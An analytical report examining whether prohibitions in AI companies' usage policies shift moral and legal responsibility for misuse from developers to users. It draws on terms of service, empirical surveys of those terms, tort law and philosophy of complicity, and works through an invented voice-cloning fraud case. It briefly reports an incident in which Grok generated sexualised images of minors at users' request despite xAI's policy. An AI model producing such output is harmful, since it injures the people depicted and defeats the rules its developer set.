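# Does prohibiting misuse in a usage policy shift moral responsibility away from AI developers?

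## What usage policies say and whom they bind

A usage policy is the part of an AI company's terms, or of its model licence, that lists what people may not do with the AI. Many companies call it an acceptable-use policy. The lists cover fraud, weapons work, malware, harassment and sexual images of real people, among other things. Websites, cloud hosts and schools had such policies long before AI companies did. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, mentions public libraries that offer 3D printers but forbid patrons to print guns.

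People argue about AI usage policies because a company can cite one to shift blame after its product is misused. If someone makes a fake nude of a classmate with an image generator, or writes phishing emails with a chatbot, the company can reply that it prohibited this, that the user agreed to the prohibition and broke it, and that the blame therefore belongs to the user. Whether this is a good reply depends partly on moral philosophy and law, and partly on what the policies contain and who has agreed to them.

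### From developer to user

The developer is the company that trains a model and releases it or sells access to it. A deployer is a business that builds the model into its own product or uses it in its own work, such as a bank that puts a chatbot on its website. The user is the person who gives the system instructions. A third party is someone harmed by the use who never agreed to any terms, like the classmate in the fake picture. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

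A developer can impose its rules most simply through account terms. Anyone who opens a ChatGPT account accepts OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which require users to follow the company's usage policies. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, likewise requires consumers to follow its policy and holds them responsible for all activity under their accounts.

Deployers sign a business contract instead. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* lets a customer build OpenAI's models into its own applications and offer those applications to "End Users". OpenAI's *Business Terms* incorporate the usage policies, so the deployer accepts the prohibitions along with the access. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to "anyone who submits inputs", expressly including the end users of other firms' products that run on Claude. Anthropic requires those firms to tell customers that they are talking to an AI, but the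 notice need not name Anthropic or Claude. A bank's customer could therefore be subject to Anthropic's policy without ever seeing Anthropic's name.

Another firm often stands between the developer and the user. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services sell access to many developers' models under their own contracts, and Klyman found it unclear how far those contracts alter the developers' policies.

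Developers of open-weight models write their prohibitions into the licence, because anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own machines without an account. The licence for Grok 2, an open-weight model from Elon Musk's company xAI, permits commercial use "solely if you and your affiliates abide by all of the guardrails" in xAI's acceptable-use policy. Such licences are widely used. Klyman reports that by 2024, more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, used the one Meta wrote for Llama 2.

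Account terms, business contracts and licences all depend on agreement, though whether a court would hold every party to them is a separate question. The third party has not agreed to anything, so she hasn't accepted a risk or promised to seek redress only from the user. She may not know which company's model made the picture.

### Prohibitions, disclaimers and indemnities

The documents contain three kinds of clause that bear on responsibility, and people tend to run them together.

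OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using the company's services for "weapons development, procurement, or use" or for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". Anthropic writes its headings as orders, such as "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits content that "facilitates non-consensual intimate imagery". xAI, which now trades as SpaceXSI, bars "undressing or nudifying real persons" in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), under a general request to "be a good human". All four companies also forbid users to bypass safeguards, so a person who tricks a model into helping with a scam breaks two rules.

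Breaking a usage policy does not always wrong anybody, though. OpenAI forbids people to use its models' output to train a rival model, a rule that protects OpenAI. Anthropic forbids erotic chat, which many adults would consider their own business. A defence that blames a user for breaching a policy therefore works only if that particular breach was wrong.

The companies can also make exceptions to their own policies. OpenAI grants them to selected partners case by case. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for government customers, and Google may make exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Because developers still decide who may do what, it is hard to see them as sellers who have no say in how people use the product.

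Disclaimers limit what the user can recover from the company. OpenAI has users accept that they rely on its output "at your sole risk", and it caps its total liability at $100 or the user's last twelve months of fees, whichever is greater. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) include the statement "We are not responsible for User Content or Agentic Actions". "User Content" includes what Grok produces as well as what the user typed, and "Agentic Actions" are things Grok does on the user's behalf, such as running code or sending messages. But a disclaimer only works against a person who accepted it, so it can reduce what the user recovers from the company but does not affect the classmate's complaint.

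An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs, so if the classmate sues the company, the company can require the user to pay those costs. SpaceXSI requires this promise from every consumer, while OpenAI's consumer terms require it only "if you are a business or organization". Anthropic's commercial terms, in the copy kept by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, require business customers to cover third-party claims over their users' breaches of the usage policy, so a business may have to pay for the misconduct of a stranger who used its website.

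A company needs an indemnity from its users only because a third party might sue the company and win. If prohibiting misuse were enough to protect the company from liability, the indemnity would be worth little more than the cost of defending hopeless lawsuits. The indemnity also does not affect the injured person's claim. It determines who pays afterwards, and it helps the company only if the user can be found and has money. With fraudsters, often neither is true.

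### What surveys of the terms have found

Klyman's study is now mostly of historical interest, but it was a careful first look. For each of 30 developers, he searched the terms of service for use restrictions, then the licence on its main model, then any separate document that either of these made binding. He read the policies line by line and listed every distinct restriction, 127 in all. He then recorded which developers had each one in a table that dates from April 2024.

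All 30 policies prohibited illegal content, but they otherwise varied widely. Anthropic's policy had 69 of the 127 restrictions, while that of the Technology Innovation Institute, in the United Arab Emirates, had 6. Misinformation and harassment appeared in 26 policies each, child sexual abuse material in 21, and weapons in only 7. Klyman suspected that some developers were responding more to political and reputational risk than to the size of the harm. These numbers should be read with care because he counted only explicit mentions, and a general ban on illegal use covers much of what a short policy leaves out. They still show that each developer decided for itself what to prohibit. Klyman also listed xAI's first open model, Grok-1, among models released with no use restrictions, so the Grok 2 licence is a change of practice.

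He found that developers of open-weight models listed an average of 24.5 prohibitions, against 20 for developers who kept their models behind an account. Part of the difference comes from standard licences that many open developers copy, and part may come from which companies have a policy at all. He also suggested that developers who can't enforce their rules against individual users give up little by adding more. If that is even partly right, the length of a list is weak evidence of how seriously a developer takes the misuse on it.

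Klyman had less data on enforcement because developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies. Enforcement by resellers was no clearer. A cloud provider that offers several developers' models would have to enforce several substantially different policies, and he saw little evidence that such providers were filtering requests to match them.

Forbidding misuse is one of four things a company can do about it:

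- It can forbid the use in its terms.
- It can train the model to refuse the request.
- It can filter, with software that checks prompts and outputs and blocks some of them.
- It can monitor how people use the system and ban those who abuse it.

Companies change how they enforce their usage policies. OpenAI used to review applications that other businesses built on its models before they went live. In October 2022 it stopped making those businesses wait for approval, and in November it dropped registration and turned to monitoring for violations. Its 2026 policy brings back prior approval for national security and law enforcement users, and for services that give others direct access to its models. Developers of open-weight models have fewer options because they cannot filter or monitor a copy that runs on somebody else's computer.

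A company can also prohibit misuse without adequate measures to prevent it. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that Grok created and published sexualised images of minors on the social network X at users' request, in apparent violation of xAI's own policy. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that about two weeks later the company announced it had added technical measures to stop the Grok account editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The company changed its software, while its policy remained the same kind of document as other companies' policies.

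X responded to the scandal by repeating that only users are responsible for outputs. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, cite this as a recent example of a position they found across the industry. They examined the consumer terms of six services (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and DeepSeek) as presented to customers in the European Union in November 2025. The terms ran to 21 documents, and two people separately answered 59 questions about each service. The two gave different answers in 29 cases, and in 57 only one of them found anything, which suggests that the texts are hard to read even for researchers with a checklist. An adjudicator settled the differences.

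All six companies made users solely responsible for ensuring that outputs met the rules, and liable for those outputs, particularly when third parties complain. No company accepted liability for outputs or gave users guidance on how to meet their responsibility, though all six reserved the right to suspend or terminate accounts for violations.

Pandit and colleagues call these responsibilities unworkable. An output depends on the user's prompt, the model, and hidden instructions that the company adds to the prompt, and the user controls only what they write. If the output breaks a rule, the user can only reword the request and hope for a better result. Klyman had a harder case in mind when he accused developers of misallocating responsibility, in which the person held responsible is a vulnerable user who turns to a chatbot for help harming themselves. Both points seem right for violations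 that the user did not intend or could not help. They have much less force when someone asks for a phishing email and gets one, because that user intended the violation and had all the control needed to commit it.

In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) asked a narrower question about far more products. They selected 86 generative-AI products from a venture-capital firm's ranking of popular web tools and a law firm's watch list, collected the terms in the first half of 2025, and had at least two research assistants code each set. Their main liability concern was copyright, which a user may infringe unknowingly because nobody can predict exactly what the model will produce.

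Newman and Sawicki found that 75 of the 86 products required the user to indemnify the company, and only two, Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot, promised the user anything similar for infringing output. Breaking the terms was enough to trigger the user's obligation in 64 of the 75, and simply using the service could trigger it in 60. These triggers are general, so the clauses would seem to cover a claim over a fake nude as well as one over a copied song. Newman and Sawicki call users "copyright crumple zones", after the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the rest. The phrase is adapted from Madeleine Clare Elish's work on people who take the blame for automated systems. They note that the user pays even where copyright law would have held the company liable, but grant that it may be unfair to make the company pay when a user deliberately evades its guardrails. That concession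 is sensible, though most of the clauses they studied don't distinguish deliberate evasion from other use.

Big customers get better terms, such as the promise in OpenAI's *Service Terms* to indemnify enterprise customers against certain claims over output. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) notes that OpenAI withdraws this protection from customers who "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features. Here, at least, OpenAI ties responsibility to what the customer did with the safeguards, which looks fairer than making every user answer for everything.

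Treude's subject was coding tools, some of which now plan and carry out long pieces of work with little supervision. Two researchers read 14 policy documents for nine such tools, as they stood in February 2026, and classified their terms on ownership of the output, responsibility for it, data handling and delegated work. The same documents typically gave users both the rights to the generated code and responsibility for its correctness and legality. They made no allowance for how much the software had done by itself. In Treude's phrase, the terms collapse "delegation" into "use". He thinks this was coherent when a person reviewed each suggestion but becomes doubtful when an agent makes a string of changes that nobody has looked at.

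The newest terms go further. SpaceXSI now disclaims all liability for Grok's agentic actions as far as the law permits. Anthropic makes users responsible for ensuring that any agents they build or deploy comply with its usage policy, including when those agents act through browsers and connected systems. These surveys cover only the companies' written terms, and none of them measured how often a company has actually sought payment from a user.

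## What it would mean for responsibility to shift

Companies use the word "responsible" in their terms to mean different things. GitHub gives users of Copilot, its coding assistant, the task of making sure that a suggestion infringes nobody's rights. Treude found that Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, requires users to indemnify it against certain legal claims, which is a financial obligation. A user could do the task badly, or pay the claim, without deserving blame for what happened. So whether a usage policy shifts responsibility may depend on which kind of responsibility is meant.

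In an invented example, a company sells a voice-cloning service that uses a short recording of a person to produce new speech in the same voice. Its usage policy forbids imitating people without their consent, and users must accept the policy to open an account. One user finds a clip of a young man on social media, clones his voice and uses it to phone the young man's grandmother. Pretending to be her grandson, the user says he is in jail and needs money for bail. She sends $9,000 and never gets it back. When she learns how the scam was done and complains to the company, it replies that it prohibited exactly this.

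### Five senses of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart sorted out the senses of the word in the 1960s with a story about a sea captain, which *Hart on Responsibility* quotes. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, but he got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. The same word describes a duty that he had and a disaster that he caused. Philosophers have since drawn up slightly different lists. Five senses matter for usage policies:

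- causing the harm, or being one of its causes
- having a duty to prevent it
- deserving blame for it
- having to answer for it, which means owing an explanation to the people it affected
- owing compensation

Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, uses the example of a guest who knocks over an expensive vase at a party. The guest caused the vase to break, but a host who angrily asks who is responsible probably wants to know whose fault it was, and perhaps who will pay. If somebody shoved the guest, he caused the damage but is not at fault. If he merely tripped, he might offer to replace the vase, although nobody should resent him.

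A usage policy cannot change who caused a harm. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, use an inclusive test under which an actor is a cause if their action was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient to produce the outcome. If the grandmother would have hung up on a stranger's voice, then by this test both the cloning service and the user who made the call are causes. The company might object that the user would otherwise have used a rival service. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, considers unused backups that would have produced the harm if needed, and concludes that their suppliers are not responsible. Here the backup is the rival's software, so the objection clears the rival but not the company whose software the user used.

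A policy can create duties. The user of the voice service has to get consent before cloning anyone's voice, even for a harmless joke. Porter and colleagues set conditions for imposing a duty fairly: it should be clear, suited to the context, feasible for the person who has it, and compatible with their other duties. The consent rule seems to meet these conditions. The general duty to keep every output within the rules meets them less well, since Pandit and colleagues found that the services they studied listed prohibitions without stating what the service was suitable for. Giving a duty to one person also doesn't take it away from another, just as parents who hire a babysitter still have to lock up the medicines.

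On Porter and colleagues' account, a person deserves blame only if they caused the harm, acted voluntarily, could reasonably have foreseen the result and fell short of a moral duty. A usage policy bears mainly on foresight, for both users and developers. A rule against imitating people makes it hard for a user who accepted it to claim he didn't know about it, and just as hard for the company that wrote it to claim it never thought of the danger.

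The duty to answer arises more easily than blame. For Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, responsibility is basically the ability to account for oneself by offering a justification or an excuse. People can therefore be responsible in this sense and still have a perfectly good justification. Kiener goes further and holds that someone must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The parents can ask the driver what happened, and it would be disrespectful for the driver to brush them off with a remark about bad luck. Kiener admits that this argument is not conclusive. The philosopher David Shoemaker thinks that people answer only for what reflects their judgment, and the accident does not reflect the driver's.

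I think the voice-cloning company has to answer on either view, because the company itself decided to sell the service with only those precautions. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that people owe reasons to everyone their actions affect, and that the people affected must be able to understand those reasons. The grandmother is one of those people. "We prohibited it" may be a good or bad answer to her, but because it is an answer, it can't excuse the company from giving her one.

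Finally, responsibility for compensation is often assigned separately from punishment. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, a court sentenced the safety driver for endangerment. Uber settled the family's civil case, and prosecutors said the company was not criminally liable. Porter and colleagues treat the case as an example of a "liability sink", in which one person near the accident absorbs liability that others should share.

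### Shifting, sharing and adding

Suppose that the company and the user would both bear some responsibility if there were no usage policy, and the company then adopts one. Three things might happen:

- Shifting: the user gains the responsibility that the developer loses.
- Sharing: each bears a part, and the parts make up one whole.
- Adding: the user is fully to blame, and the developer is no less to blame than before.

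People who talk about shifting blame usually assume that there is a fixed amount of it, so that more for one person must mean less for another. Kiener rejects this with a common philosophical example. Two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. A lone assassin would have been fully to blame. The second assassin doesn't change the first one's aim, knowledge or shot, and provides no excuse. So the first is still fully to blame, and by the same reasoning so is the second.

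If blame had to add up to 100%, two assassins who killed someone together would each deserve half as much blame as a lone killer, and a hundred assassins would each deserve a hundredth. A murderer could then reduce his blame by recruiting accomplices. Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who wrote that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". A person can be fully responsible without being solely responsible, but company statements that blame the user tend to treat the two as the same.

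English criminal law has long held some helpers liable without reducing the main offender's liability. The Accessories and Abettors Act of 1861, quoted in Kaiserman's *Against Accomplice Liability* (2021), makes anyone who aids a serious offence liable to be "tried, indicted, and punished as a principal offender". Kaiserman himself would abolish accomplice liability, so the Act is evidence only that a legal system can work this way. A company that knows nothing of a particular fraud is also very different from the helpers the Act was written to cover.

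The assassins are also an imperfect model for the voice company, because each of them did enough to kill on his own, whereas the cloning service harms nobody until a user makes a call with it. A closer comparison would be two assassins whose bullets kill only in combination. The philosopher Sara Bernstein holds that in such cases a person's responsibility is proportionate to their causal contribution, which would let the company claim less responsibility than the user.

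Kiener accepts the principle but doubts that it settles much, because the size of a contribution depends on what causation is. If causing something means transferring energy to it, each of these assassins contributes less than one whose bullet was enough to kill by itself. If it means making a difference, each contributes more, because the victim would have lived if either had not fired. On that second theory, a cloned voice is a large contribution to a fraud that would have failed without it.

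The user's guilt does not reduce the company's share of responsibility, even if that share is small. Kiener relies on Kaiserman's principle that how responsible someone is for an outcome depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the relation between them. If a falling rock had supplied the second blow instead of a second assassin, the first assassin would have contributed just as much, and there would be nobody to share the blame with. So a company that wants to show that it deserves little or no blame has to point to its own conduct, and it might well succeed. A developer that took every reasonable precaution could be blameless while the user is wholly to blame, but the user would have been wholly to blame anyway, so no blame has shifted.

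Some philosophers use "shared responsibility" in a different sense. Buddeberg, following Karl-Otto Apel, uses it to mean a duty that people have together to notice problems and work out who should deal with them. Apel says explicitly that this leaves individual responsibility in place, so in this report's terms it adds responsibility rather than shifting it.

### Why compensation is different

Compensation is meant to make up the grandmother's $9,000 loss, so the amounts paid by the two parties at fault do have to add up to $9,000. Many courts divide compensation by percentages of fault. In *Graves v. North Eastern Services* (2015), Utah's Supreme Court held that the fault to be divided includes deliberate wrongs as well as carelessness. The defendants owed a duty of care in hiring, training and supervising their employees, so the ruling allowed a careless employer's share to shrink because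 a deliberate wrongdoer also had a share.

Suppose a court finds the voice-cloning company liable and assigns 80% of the fault to the user and 20% to the company, so the user owes $7,200 and the company $1,800. If the court instead cuts the company's share to 10% because of its usage policy, the user owes $8,100 and the company $900. Someone who argues that usage policies shift responsibility can fairly cite this as a real shift.

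But the user has probably vanished. If each party owes only its own share, the grandmother collects $1,800 without the policy and $900 with it. The user is now liable for the other $900, but the grandmother is the one who goes without it. Under the older rule of joint and several liability, she could collect the whole $9,000 from the company, which would then have to recover the user's share from him. The percentages would affect only how the company and the user divide the loss.

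Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential statement of US law on civil wrongs, a person who is liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong also owes the wrongdoer's share of the damages. The rule would apply, for instance, to a motel owner with a duty to protect guests from foreseeable crime, as in the Indiana Supreme Court case *Santelli v. Rahmatullah*. The rule makes sense because the owner's whole duty was to guard against the criminal, so it would be odd if the criminal's guilt removed most of the owner's liability for failing to do so. States don't have to follow the Restatement, however, and the rule would help the grandmother only if the company had a duty to protect her from voice fraud.

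Establishing who is responsible for an outcome also doesn't settle who should pay for it. Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), a philosophy blog, sets out Nicole Vincent's argument that getting from one to the other takes a further moral premise, which people often assume without defending. A bank that refunds fraud victims pays for harm it may not be to blame for. Someone can also be to blame without having to pay, so a rule that exempted an AI developer from paying would not prove that it was blameless.

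### The argument for shifting

X's response to the Grok scandal, that only users are responsible for outputs, is a conclusion without its premises. A sympathetic version of the full argument would go like this:

1. The user accepted the prohibition.
2. The harm is the user's act.
3. The user chose it freely, and a free wrongdoer answers for the wrong.
4. By forbidding the use, the developer did what it reasonably owed.
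5. What the user answers for, the developer does not.

Therefore, when a forbidden use harms someone, the user answers for the harm and the developer does not.

Later sections test premises (2), (3) and (4). Premise (2) depends on whose act it is when software generates the words or the voice. Premise (3) depends on how far one person's free choice relieves the people who made the act possible of responsibility. Premise (4) takes the longest to assess because it depends on what a developer owes when it designs the system, enforces its policy and responds to misuse it finds.

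Premise (5) assumes a fixed quantity of blame, which the example of the two assassins refutes. It also makes the policy irrelevant, because the conclusion follows from (2), (3) and (5) alone, without any mention of a policy. If the harm is the user's free act, and the developer isn't responsible for anything the user is responsible for, then the voice-cloning company would be just as innocent had it never forbidden anything. It would be innocent even if it had advertised its voices to swindlers, as long as the swindlers acted freely. Hardly anyone who cites a usage policy can believe this, because the policy would then make no difference to the developer's responsibility.

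A defender could retreat to the weaker premise that the developer doesn't answer for what the user answers for, as long as the developer did what it owed. That is much more plausible, but the conclusion now depends entirely on premise (4), and the user's guilt makes no difference. A developer that did everything it owed would also be blameless if the harm had been a pure accident, and someone else's worse behavior doesn't excuse a developer that fell short.

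If the purpose of blame is to deter misconduct, it seems sensible to hold both the user and the developer responsible rather than choose one, because the user can decide not to defraud people and the company can change its product. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) surveys accounts of what blame is for, including Daniel Dennett's view that the threat of sanctions keeps roughly rational people in line. Gogoshin doubts that our practices of blame do as much good as their defenders think, but those doubts apply to blaming users as much as to blaming developers.

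Kiener takes seriously a better practical worry, that if everyone who contributed must answer, a victim may face a dozen parties who each send her to the next. Kiener holds that having to answer is a yes-or-no matter but that the strength of the obligation can vary, so it may be right to approach the most responsible person first. The grandmother should start with the user, if she can find him. This order is sensible, and the company still has to answer.

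### What the user's agreement can do

Premise (1), that the user accepted the prohibition, is true as a matter of record in the invented case. The agreement gives the company some rights against the user. It can close his account, and Pandit and colleagues found that Anthropic's terms for Claude also allow degrading the service, without explaining what that involves. A user who clicked "accept" and then loses his account for cloning strangers has no good grounds for complaint.

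The agreement makes the user's fraud only a little worse, though, by adding a broken promise to the company. Tricking a grandmother out of her savings was already wrong. If he had borrowed a friend's account and never seen the terms, he would owe her the same apology and $9,000.

The prohibition would matter more when the user might not know he was doing anything wrong. Suppose another user clones his brother's voice for a birthday message without asking him. Only the policy could have told him about the consent rule, so whether he knew it depends on whether he read the policy, and he may not have known where to look. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) describes how Google has one set of terms for developers who connect to its Gemini models, wider terms for its other developer services and a separate policy on prohibited uses, which makes it hard for users to tell which rules apply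 to them.

Reading the terms once may not be enough either. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that if people are warned at sign-up that an AI assistant tends to flatter them, the warning fails when they need it, because they forget it or decide that it doesn't apply to the present conversation. It also cites research on terms of service as evidence that agreement at sign-up is a poor substitute for candour. The paper is about assistants that people come to trust, so the parallel with a voice-cloning tool is only partial, but users of both often forget rules they accepted months ago.

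So the agreement adds least where the wrong is obvious, and where it isn't, the agreement is weak evidence that the user knowingly broke a rule. Still, a person who accepts terms unread has had the chance to read them, and it seems fair that he should bear some of the risk of what they contain, such as losing his account. A company can also do better than a single click at sign-up. If the voice service asked for confirmation of consent each time someone uploaded a recording, the brother would know the rule when he uploaded his.

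None of this affects the grandmother's claim, because she agreed to nothing. The U.S. Supreme Court's *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002) shows how firmly the law holds that an agreement binds only those who made it. Waffle House, a restaurant chain, required its employees to take disputes to private arbitration instead of court. It fired Eric Baker after he had a seizure, and he complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination. When the agency sued, Waffle House tried to hold the agency to Baker's agreement.

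The Court refused, even though the agency was seeking back pay and damages that would have gone directly to Baker. "It goes without saying that a contract cannot bind a nonparty," it wrote, in a line the State Bar of Michigan quotes. The Court also relied on the agency's own powers under the statute, so the case doesn't settle every dispute about people who never signed. The grandmother's position is simpler than the agency's because she would be suing over her own loss, and nobody connected with her ever accepted the company's terms.

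The same principle limits what she can do with the policy. Porter and colleagues note that, with narrow exceptions, the parties to a contract owe their contractual duties only to each other. She therefore probably can't sue for breach of contract, either against the user for breaking the consent rule or against the company for failing to enforce it. She would have to sue the user for the fraud itself. Her most likely claim against the company would be negligence, and she would have to show that it owed her a duty of care and that its breach of that duty caused her loss.

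## The user's free choice and the developer's complicity

Premise (3) of the argument for shifting responsibility is that the user chose the harm freely, and that a free wrongdoer is responsible for the wrong. The man who cloned a voice and phoned the grandmother is certainly responsible for the fraud. But the company's defense also requires that his free choice relieve those who unintentionally made the fraud possible. Lawyers and philosophers have debated this for decades, mostly in cases involving drug suppliers, arms dealers and hired killers.

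### The case for stopping at the user

Hart and the lawyer Tony Honoré gave the best-known version of the case in *Causation in the Law*. They held that people rarely trace responsibility back through someone else's voluntary act. Their rule, quoted in *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), is that the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility, unless the two are acting together. Lawyers call such an intervention an intervening act, or *novus actus interveniens*.

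The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the rule in *Kennedy (No 2)*, where one man had given another a syringe of heroin. The second man injected himself and died. The court held that the supplier did not cause the death, because the other man had chosen to inject. The voice-cloning company seems to have a stronger case than the supplier in *Kennedy*, since its product is lawful and most of its customers do nothing wrong with it. The same software can make a birthday message or a fake call from jail, and only the user's choices determine which.

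There is a good moral reason for a rule like this. People can only do their work if they don't have to answer for whatever strangers do with the things they sell, teach or lend. Otherwise a chemistry teacher would have to vet her pupils and a hardware shop would have to question everyone who wanted a hammer, and most of the people under suspicion would be honest. Holding only the wrongdoer responsible also treats him as someone who could have chosen otherwise.

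Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, doubts that freedom is what limits our responsibility for other people's wrongs. He thinks the main limit is practical, because people are usually much better placed to prevent their own wrongs than anyone else's, so it makes more sense for them to focus on their own conduct. If he is right, the excuse is weaker for an AI company than for a teacher, because a company can change its product once and affect every user, while a teacher can't follow her pupils home.

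The rule seems to match how people think. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers finds support in experimental psychology for Hart and Honoré's idea that people pick out voluntary choices and abnormal events as causes. This is evidence about which cause people name when they have to choose one, but it doesn't show that they would excuse everyone else.

### Feinberg's objection

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg thought Hart and Honoré had drawn the line in the wrong place. He denied that an act must belong either to the person who does it or to the person who prompted it, because people cause each other to do things voluntarily all the time. He preferred the principle that "the more expectable human behavior is", voluntary or not, the less likely it is to break the causal connection. *Novus Actus and Beyond* takes "expectable" to cover both the sort of thing someone would do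 and conduct that the person who acted earlier expected because of special knowledge.

English courts often reach the results that Feinberg's principle would suggest, whatever rule they cite. When a police officer shot a hostage whom a gunman was holding in front of him, the officer acted voluntarily, and carelessly enough to make the police liable for negligence, but the gunman was still responsible. More commonly, a doctor whose bad treatment kills a wounded patient may be liable for the death, and so may the person who inflicted the wound.

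Feinberg's principle supports the grandmother's case, because telephone fraud is an expectable use of a convincing copy of a stranger's voice, but it doesn't settle it. Feinberg also asked how strong a push the earlier person gave, since somebody who needs hardly any prompting acts mostly out of his own character. The company didn't push the user, who already had a plan and bought a tool for it. Expectability alone would also implicate too many sellers, because anyone who sells enough kitchen knives can expect that a customer will eventually stab somebody.

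The rule about intervening acts was never meant to excuse accomplices. Hart and Honoré excluded people who act together from it, and the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, who put responsibility on the last person to make a free decision, added "along with his accomplices". So even if the user's choice means that the company did not cause the loss, the company could still be responsible for helping the user. Whether it is depends on what makes someone an accomplice.

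### What makes someone an accomplice

*Christopher Kutz on Complicity* quotes the philosopher's principle that people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally participate in it, "independently of the actual difference I make". For example, an airman who helped bomb Dresden is accountable even if he can truthfully say that the city would have burned without him. The principle would also cover a partner who looked up the grandmother's phone number for the fraudster, but not the company, which never joined the fraud. It fits the company's own staff better, at least for what the company itself does. An engineer who helps with a launch she knows is reckless can't excuse herself by saying that it would have gone ahead without her.

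Gardner thinks that accomplices always make a difference, and that they make it through someone else's wrong. If a man pays a hitman to kill his enemy, only the hitman is the killer, but the client brought the killing about and has to answer for that. On Gardner's account, we can trace causes through a free person and still hold that person fully responsible. Kaiserman thinks it shouldn't matter whether a contribution ran through another person's act. Both would ask what the voice-cloning company contributed, so their views lead to much the same judgment of it.

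*On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) also defines complicity as a causal contribution to a wrong that somebody else commits. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is a principal wrongdoer. People who merely pardon a wrong afterwards may contribute nothing to it, in which case they are less than complicit. Everyone between these extremes is complicit to some degree.

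Lepora and Goodin's measures of the degree of complicity include how essential, central, close and irreversible the contribution was, according to the review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*. In the formula set out in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, blame also depends on how bad the main wrong was, how voluntary and knowing the help was, and how far the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose. *What is complicity?* points out that a bank teller whom robbers force to hand over money is complicit but not to blame, because she had no real choice. Helpers can deserve blame even if they didn't share the wrongdoer's purpose.

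Four of these factors make a usable checklist for the voice-cloning company:

- How essential was its help? Nearly essential, because the fraud needed a voice that the grandmother would recognise.
- How near was it to the harm? Quite near, since the user made the voice and then made the call himself. The company's own decisions came earlier, and it didn't aim them at her.
- How much did it know? Nothing about this user, but it knew that some users would try this, since it wrote a rule against it.
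- How far did it share the plan? Not at all.

On this account the company is modestly complicit, and whether it deserves blame depends mostly on what it knew about the fraud and what it could have done about it. Its usage policy helps its case only on what it could have done. The policy is evidence that the company didn't want the fraud, but few people suspected that it did, and Lepora and Goodin don't require a shared purpose for blame.

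Gardner would let the company justify its contribution before calling it an accomplice, so a company that took proper care might not be complicit at all. Lepora and Goodin might call the same company complicit but blameless. They disagree mainly about how to use the word "complicit", and both accounts judge the company by its own conduct.

### Locksmiths, gun dealers, car keys and chemicals

Some cases without any AI help to show which facts matter.

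A locksmith teaches an evening class, and one of his twenty pupils later burgles a house. The lessons helped, but the locksmith is not to blame, because he had no way of telling this pupil from the nineteen who wanted to open their own locks. If the pupil had instead asked how to open the lock on his ex-wife's new flat, and the locksmith had shown him, the locksmith would be complicit. The pupil chose just as freely in both cases, so his freedom can't be what cleared the locksmith in the first.

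A gun dealer's customer passes the background check, asks which pistol is easiest to hide, and remarks that a certain man is going to be sorry. The dealer has him sign a promise to use the gun lawfully, then sells it to him. The promise serves the same purpose as a usage policy, but it doesn't excuse the dealer, who learned far more from the customer's remark than from his signature. Without such signs, the dealer would probably be blameless, but the signature would have little to do with that either.

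A woman who lends her car to a drunk friend is to blame if he hits somebody, even if he promised to drive slowly, because she could see the danger and could easily have refused. If he was sober when he borrowed the car and got drunk afterwards, she did nothing wrong, unless she knew that he usually did this. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare on Hart and Honoré describe a car whose owner leaves it unlocked in an area with a lot of theft. The thief is entirely guilty of stealing it, but if a borrower had left it unlocked, the owner would have a complaint against the borrower as well.

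The chemical supplier is the closest comparison to an AI company. It has thousands of customers and knows that a few people buy such chemicals to make bombs, but not which of its own customers, if any, do so. If it checks who its customers are and questions unusual orders, it has done its part, even when a careful criminal gets through. But if it delivers a tonne of ammonium nitrate to a city flat because the buyer ticked a box marked "farm use", it is to blame, even though it didn't know his plan. So it seems that knowing in general that some customers will do harm can be enough for blame when the harm is grave and the obvious check is easy.

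The voice-cloning service sits somewhere between the chemical supplier and the gun dealer. Its user has to type in what the cloned voice will say, so the story about jail and bail money passes through the company's computers before the grandmother hears it. Few chemical suppliers receive a written description of the crime with the order. But if no employee reads the script, the company doesn't know about the fraud in the way the gun dealer knows about his customer's grudge, and courts have their own tests of knowledge and intent.

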